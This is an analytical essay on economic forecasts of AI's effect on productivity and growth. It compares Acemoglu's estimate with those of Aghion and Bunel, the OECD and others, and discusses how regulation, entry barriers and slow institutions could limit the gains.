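The measured savings come from tools that are now very old. Noy and Zhang's participants used ChatGPT-3.5 on tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and the customer service assistant dates from 2020 and 2021. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, where success is easy to verify but there is no simple route to it. Acemoglu's second condition for an easy task, a simple link between actions and results, has therefore mattered less than the first. He partly anticipated this when he described protein folding as a hard problem in which AI could outperform people because researchers can observe the correct result.

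Better tools alone would not make the forecast large, however. Even if AI did all the labour in the affected tasks for free, the gain over ten years would be only about 3% at σ = 0.5 (second row of the table). The 23% matters more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel object that it reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study and assumes no cost reductions for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues' own projections reach about 50% within ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by half each year. Acemoglu had already argued that cheaper chips do not lower the cost of programming and data in proportion. He considers 30% in a more optimistic case, which raises the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

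Computer vision is also a doubtful guide to general-purpose language models. Many firms can now use the same model for many tasks, and running it usually costs little compared with a professional's wage. But the 23% also has to account for everything else that slows adoption, since the formula has no separate term for reorganising a business or training its staff. Acemoglu mentions research suggesting that digital technologies took at least 20 years to produce their main productivity gains. Arguing for a much higher number therefore requires evidence, beyond low running costs, that firms will use AI widely.

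Three further omissions lower the estimate. First, Acemoglu does not count improvements in tasks that machines already do, because he thinks AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti show why this matters over longer periods. If firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, the switch itself does not raise productivity, and the gains come from the machine's later improvement. A static estimate based on the savings from early tools misses most of this improvement, though ten years limits how much of it can happen.

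Acemoglu also excludes AI's effects on science because revolutionary advances seem unlikely within ten years. This omission could be large even without revolutionary advances. Suppose TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year and φ is −2, Jones and Tonetti's value for how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 10% increase in research output, sustained for the decade, would then raise TFP by about 0.9%, more than his entire estimate. Doubling research output would raise it by about 8%. These figures are upper limits on the effect within the decade, because they assume that new ideas reach production immediately and most take years.

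The last omission is new tasks for workers, such as an electrician using AI to diagnose unfamiliar faults. Acemoglu believes that these tasks could bring much larger gains but that the industry is concentrating on automation and advertising. Some new tasks might be harmful. In a very speculative example, manipulative social media and an arms race in computer security add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He held the same position after publication, when he asked in an interview for MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* where the new tasks would come from and said that nobody yet knew. That piece gives his GDP estimate as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

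### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and replace three of its four inputs. They put exposed tasks at 60% of the economy, the profitable fraction at 50% and the labour saving at 40%, and keep the labour share at 0.57. Multiplying these gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, which is about ten times Acemoglu's result. Complementarity is still unimportant, since the exact gain is 7.3% at σ = 0 and 8.1% at σ = 1.

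Relative to Acemoglu's estimate, Aghion and Bunel's higher exposure figure triples the gain, their higher profitable fraction roughly doubles it, and their larger savings raise it by half. The exposure figure is also the least certain of the three. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and Aghion and Bunel assume that a given share of tasks represents the same share of GDP. If exposure is 20% and their other inputs are right, the gain falls to 2.3% over ten years. Their own estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. As a check, they estimate that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the American digital boom and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe. Like Acemoglu, they leave out AI's effects on research.

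*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) provides newer evidence on savings from an experiment in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, either with one of 13 AI models or without AI. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and each additional year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. Extrapolating to the middle of the next decade gives a productivity gain of 175%. The paper puts this figure into Acemoglu's formula, drops the 23% limit on profitability, and obtains a productivity gain of 20% over ten years.

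That result is too high because the paper uses a productivity gain where Hulten's theorem requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who does 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the time to do the same work, so the labour saving is 64%. With this correction, the same multiplication gives 7.2%, and the exact gain at σ = 0.5 is 8.5%.

Acemoglu's published inputs give an estimate of 0.66%. Replacing his 27% saving with 45%, which corresponds to an 81% productivity gain, raises the estimate to 1.1%. Keeping the 27% saving but dropping the profitability limit raises it to 2.9%. How widely firms use AI therefore affects the estimate considerably more than the difference between the old tools and those in the experiment.

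The experiment also found that the people using the models were a bottleneck. On tasks that required no outside actions, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, but people working with them averaged about 4.3, no better than people with weaker models. Participants had made the best drafts worse, a loss that firms could avoid by letting AI do such tasks alone, so savings measured on assisted workers may understate the possible savings. According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use its models and obtained a range of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

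### A Baumol effect between sectors

The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief model how uneven gains change the make-up of the economy, which Acemoglu's calculation does not. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the analysis to 65 US industries and finds gains of up to 0.9 points a year. The table shows the main TFP estimates on both time scales, ignoring compounding.

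| Estimate of AI's effect on TFP | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.53–0.66% | 0.05–0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 0.68 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, corrected | 7.2% | 0.7 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | 2.5–6% | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Up to 9% | Up to 0.9 points |

The OECD method multiplies the gain per task by each sector's exposure and by the share of firms that adopt AI. In Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides, the gain is 30% and adoption after ten years is 23% or 40%, based on how quickly firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. The lower adoption rate happens to equal Acemoglu's profitability figure, but the OECD results are still higher, partly because the 30% applies to all costs rather than labour costs alone. Not multiplying by labour's share nearly doubles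 the result. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues argue in a policy brief that this is justified because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. The model also counts savings that one sector passes on to others through cheaper inputs.

The 30% is conservative in another respect. According to the appendix to the 2026 paper, earlier studies treated a 40% reduction in time as a 40% gain in productivity, but it allows 67% more output per hour. With consistent conversion, the average productivity gain in the seven experiments reviewed there is 57%, or 41% without the programming studies.

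Baumol's mechanism appears when gains differ across sectors. An abstract of the 2026 paper's conference version, reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), gives gains ranging from 0.1 percentage points in farming and mining to 3 points in finance, information technology and professional services. It describes these gains as cumulative, but they fit the economy-wide total only as annual rates. In an extreme precedent, TFP in US computer manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

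Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect is "quantitatively small" if buyers substitute easily enough between sectors or if labour and capital can move freely. Free movement helps because workers who leave the fast sector can produce more of what remains scarce, even though their move to the slow sector is part of the problem in Baumol's account. The appendix explains that if they stayed, the fast sector would produce even more of what buyers already have in abundance, its prices would fall further, and its share of GDP would shrink faster.

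A simple calculation with the appendix's model indicates the likely size of the cost disease's effect. Suppose that a quarter of the economy becomes 30% more productive over ten years and the rest 2%. TFP rises by 8.4% if spending shares stay constant, and by 8.1% if the elasticity of substitution between sectors is 0.5 and workers can move between them. The gain falls to 6.4%, about a quarter less than with constant shares, only if workers cannot move and the elasticity is as low as 0.2, the value Acemoglu uses between sectors in his wage calculations. Over a decade with gains of this size, the speed of adoption matters more than the cost disease.

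### Early evidence from productivity data

Adoption is also the easiest part of the forecasts to check. Filippucci and colleagues expect between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI in core business functions by 2034. US labour productivity has risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with more AI adoption have grown faster, but that adoption explains little of the overall improvement, most of which comes from a few industries. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes that Danish administrative data show only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours. These small effects are weak evidence against productivity gains, because employers might keep the gains or workers might produce more in the same hours.

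The Dallas Fed is more confident and attributes recent productivity growth in AI-exposed US sectors to AI. It finds no correlation between AI exposure and recent productivity growth in the European Union, where the same sectors have the same exposure by definition. This is evidence against a worldwide trend in those sectors, but other causes specific to the United States could produce the same pattern. If AI is the cause, access to the same technology has so far produced very different results in the United States and the European Union.

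## Regulation and slow-moving sectors as constraints

Regulation is one possible reason productivity has grown faster in AI-exposed sectors in the United States but not in the European Union. Many people who doubt that AI will transform the economy soon also point to regulation, and to hospitals, schools and public offices that change slowly whatever technology is available. The growth models describe bottlenecks in general, so deciding where a law or a slow institution belongs in the equations takes some interpretation.

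### Where the models mention rules

Aghion and colleagues discuss regulation only in passing, once as policy on patents and barriers to entry and once in connection with self-employment. The obstacles to rapid growth they analyse are technical, physical or related to incentives to innovate. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019), published alongside their chapter, the economist Patrick Francois notes that the political economy of AI was not a topic at the conference where they presented it.

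Acemoglu assumes competitive markets. His 23% adoption figure compares costs with benefits, and his formula has no separate term for legal obstacles.

Jones and Tonetti do not discuss regulation either. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building, which are hard to automate but not legally reserved for people. They also assume that people never take back a task once it has been automated, although a new law could require this.

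The "other productivity" term in Jones and Tonetti's model could already include some effects of regulation. It covers everything that affects productivity apart from improvements in machines and people at given tasks, including how well workers and capital are allocated. They infer that other productivity has been falling by 0.6% a year, and in their simulations this decline fades to zero. If part of the decline came from rules that keep workers out of the jobs where they are most productive, Jones and Tonetti are assuming that this problem will go away. In the case where 3% of tasks always need people, a permanent decline of 0.6% a year would cancel all of the remaining growth. But the 0.6% figure is doubtful, because if the true automation rate was half their estimate, other productivity would have been rising by about 0.6% a year.

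### Four ways to add a rule

None of the three models includes a regulator, but their equations could represent regulation in at least four ways. A rule could reserve tasks for people, delay adoption, slow improvement within a sector, or stop workers from entering it.

A rule that reserves a task for people caps the automated share of tasks however good machines become, just as if machines could not do that task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 and all other tasks cost almost nothing, halving the reserved share multiplies output by about 2.7 but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

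Francois gives a political reason to expect such a ceiling even if machines outperform people at everything. Society's goals change, so people will have to keep finding out what the machines are doing, discussing whether they still approve, and redirecting them. He expects this to take an immense amount of human work, especially in societies where everyone has a say. This work would limit output only if producing more required more of it, and deciding what an economy should produce might take no more effort when output doubles.

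In Jones and Tonetti's model, switching a task to machines normally brings no immediate gain when a technical ceiling disappears. A legal ban lets machines become much cheaper than workers before firms can switch, so lifting it raises output at once. Suppose tasks reserved for people account for 5% of costs and machines could do them for a tenth of what people cost. Lifting the ban would raise output by about 6% at σ = 0.3, provided the freed workers found equally productive work elsewhere.

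Many rules only delay adoption. If compliance adds 20% to the cost of using a machine, firms will wait until the machine has improved enough to offset the added cost. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improve 3.6% a year faster than people. At that rate, the wait is about five years if wages and the rental price of capital don't change. In the computer sector, where they estimate the difference at 9.5% a year, the wait is about two years.

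In a ten-year forecast, a delay reduces the number of tasks that AI affects within the period. If rules kept AI out of a quarter of the tasks that firms would otherwise hand over to it, Acemoglu's estimate would fall from 0.66% to 0.5%. Aghion and Bunel's would fall from 6.8% to 5.1%, a drop about ten times as large.

If nobody could use a new idea in production or research until a fixed time after its discovery, output could never become infinite at a finite date, even if the delay were short. During the delay, people could use only the ideas they already had, and a finite stock of ideas produces finite output. This would rule out the most extreme kind of explosive growth, although the growth rate could still rise without limit. Actual waiting periods cover only some products, so this is more a mathematical point than a prediction.

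Rules can also slow improvement within a sector, for example by requiring a new approval for every change to a medical device. The effect on overall growth starts small and increases with the sector's share of spending. If rules reduce a sector's productivity growth from 1% to 0.5% a year, overall growth falls by 0.1 percentage points when the sector accounts for a fifth of spending. If the cost disease eventually raises that share to nearly 100%, the loss approaches 0.5 points.

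The fourth possibility is a barrier to entry, such as a licensing requirement or a limit on training places. Such a barrier prevents workers whose tasks AI has taken over from moving to the work that remains scarce.

### How much entry barriers could cost

Suppose AI makes 80% of the economy, measured by cost, infinitely productive, while the other 20% does not improve. At σ = 0.3, the formula for the output limit implies that output almost exactly doubles if the slow part keeps the workers and capital it has now. If all the freed workers and capital can move into the slow part and are as productive as those already there, output rises about tenfold.

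| Share of freed inputs that enters the slow part | Inputs in the slow part, relative to today | Total output, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| All | 5.0 | 10.0 |

These figures are not a forecast, since it is unrealistic for 80% of the economy to become free while the rest stands still. Only the first row corresponds to a calculation in Jones and Tonetti's paper. The ratio between the last row and the first does not depend on σ. At σ = 0.5, output would rise fivefold if the freed inputs could not move and 25-fold if they could, again a factor of five. Admitting only a quarter of the freed inputs doubles output compared with admitting none.

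Those already working in the slow part earn about ten times as much whether or not others can enter. If nobody can enter, output doubles, and these workers and the owners of the capital there, who supply a fifth of today's inputs, share it. If everyone can enter, output rises tenfold, but the owners of all today's inputs share it. The barrier therefore hurts the people outside, whose old work is now worth nothing. A single profession can still gain by keeping others out, because its service then becomes scarcer than everything else in the slow part.

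Removing the legal barriers would not be enough to produce the result in the last row. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Luis Garicano gives the deliberately extreme example of a neurosurgeon who has to become a plumber. Most of the surgeon's skills and much of the related equipment lose their value. Garicano expects prices in the remaining sector to rise at first, because demand there increases before the new workers are ready.

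### Cowen and Garicano on slow institutions

Tyler Cowen makes slow institutions central to his forecast in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He argues that much of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and that these sectors will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. As the cost disease raises their share of the economy, better AI has less effect on measured growth.

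Deregulation would not remove all the reasons universities are slow to change. A university that is free to use AI may still not adopt it, because it is unlikely to lose its funding if it doesn't. Cowen lists slow adopters, employees who hate AI and energy shortages as obstacles alongside regulation. In the models, such sectors would automate slowly even if the law reserved no tasks for people.

Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. That is about three times the highest GDP effect in Acemoglu's range, so an emphasis on institutions need not produce the lowest forecast. From a baseline of 2%, the extra half point would make GDP about 16% higher after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Cowen does not derive the figure from a model, and he doubts that standard growth models can give reliable answers about AI.

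Garicano, who teaches at the London School of Economics and spent three years in the European Parliament, is more open to the possibility of a sudden acceleration. He argues that output depends on the supervisor's time as long as AI makes mistakes that someone has to catch. Once AI can work alone, productivity in a profession could jump. He also expects professions to resist. Lawyers might get their bar association to make it illegal to sell a house without a lawyer's signature, and doctors could seek similar protection through their medical association. Such a rule would cost little while AI still needed supervision, but far more once AI could work alone.

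The Silicon Continent newsletter article *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* applies these arguments to European law. It describes requirements for a "human in the loop" as intentional bottlenecks, and its examples include pilots on the flight deck and people who monitor trading algorithms. In a task model, the effect of such a rule depends on how much human time it requires for each additional unit of output. More flights need more pilots, so the pilot rule limits what airlines can produce with a given workforce. A duty to monitor algorithms need not limit trading much, because one person can watch an algorithm that makes thousands of trades.

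Silicon Continent also argues that an unusually large share of Europe's economy is in activities that AI may not easily improve. Governments employ roughly 20% of the workforce, and tourism accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of GDP in Spain, Italy and Greece. Both sectors include a lot of office work, so these shares alone do not show that AI will have little effect. But they make the speed at which public services adopt AI especially important for European growth.

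The Silicon Continent article considers labour market institutions the biggest obstacle, particularly rules on dismissals and workers' rights over automation decisions. It reports that Spanish firms that carry out collective dismissals owe 20 days' pay per year of service, up to 12 months' pay, and must also fund at least six months of help with finding new work. It concludes that such costs prevent many automation projects in Spain and Italy from breaking even.

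The severance payment alone would rarely have that effect if AI could replace the whole job. A firm would recover the maximum payment in one year if the AI cost almost nothing, and in four years if it cost three quarters of the worker's wage. Dismissal costs of this size are better modelled as a delay than as a ceiling on automation. They matter more when AI saves only part of a worker's time, or when the firm expects the technology to change again within a few years. The article does not estimate how much any of these rules reduces growth.

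### Whether rules will change

Governments can change regulations, but not physical limits. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discuss regulation as an objection to explosive growth in their 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They consider most of the objections they examine unlikely to be decisive, but list the intensity of regulatory responses to AI among the open questions.

One reason to expect rules to change is that the same delay lowers productivity more when technology improves faster. If a sector's productivity would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a four-year delay in adopting new technology keeps it about 8% lower than it could be. At 10% growth the loss is 32%, and at 30% growth it is 65%.

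The cost disease adds to the pressure for reform. In the illustration with 80% of the economy automated, the slow part's share of spending rises from 20% to nearly 100%. Making that part 1% more productive raises GDP by 0.2% at first, but by about 1% once its share has risen. A reform that was hardly worth the political effort before could then become one of the most valuable a government can make.

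Rules that cost society a great deal can still survive. The people who would lose from a reform often know who they are and can organise, while the benefits are spread over everyone else. Silicon Continent gives the example of taxi unions that brought Brussels to a standstill in 2022 and stalled the deregulation of ride-hailing. Officials may also expect more blame for approving a harmful product than for keeping a useful one off the market.

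Restrictions can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would justify lifting them. A city that bans driverless cars can't observe how safe they would be on its own streets. Evidence from elsewhere helps, but it doesn't always change policy quickly. When Silicon Continent published its article, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles without a driver in the United States, and no EU city had authorised a comparable commercial service.

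Finally, some rules are worth keeping even if they reduce GDP. In Acemoglu's speculative example, manipulative social media and a computer-security arms race raise GDP but reduce welfare. A rule that prevented these activities would lower measured output but make people better off.

### What faster regulators could achieve

AI could also speed up regulators by helping officials read applications, check data and draft decisions, which would shorten queues without any change in the law. But it does not shorten statutory waiting periods or public consultations, and physical tests still take as long as the process they measure. When these steps have to happen in sequence, making one instantaneous saves only the time that step used to take.

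Drugs found with AI can still take years to test and approve. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest round of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

That period includes the trial and the regulator's review. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial takes three years and the review takes one. If the regulator could decide instantly, approval would come a year sooner, which is a quarter of the total. Halving the trial would save a year and a half. Finding the drug faster would not shorten the four years.

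The trial would take time even without a regulator, because doctors have to treat patients for long enough to see whether the drug slows the disease. The law influences how much evidence a drug needs for approval. A regulator could accept a smaller trial or an earlier sign of benefit, but would then run a greater risk of approving a drug that does not work. AI might reduce this trade-off if it could predict trial results reliably, but regulators would first need to compare many predictions with real results.

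Faster review matters more when there are many drugs. Cowen imagines AI producing good drug ideas at ten times the current rate while approvals continue at the same rate, so patients get no more new drugs than before. If the regulator could also handle ten times as many applications, and enough trials could run in parallel, ten times as many drugs could reach patients each year, each after the same four years. The limit would then be how many patients are willing to join trials and how many hospitals are able to treat them.
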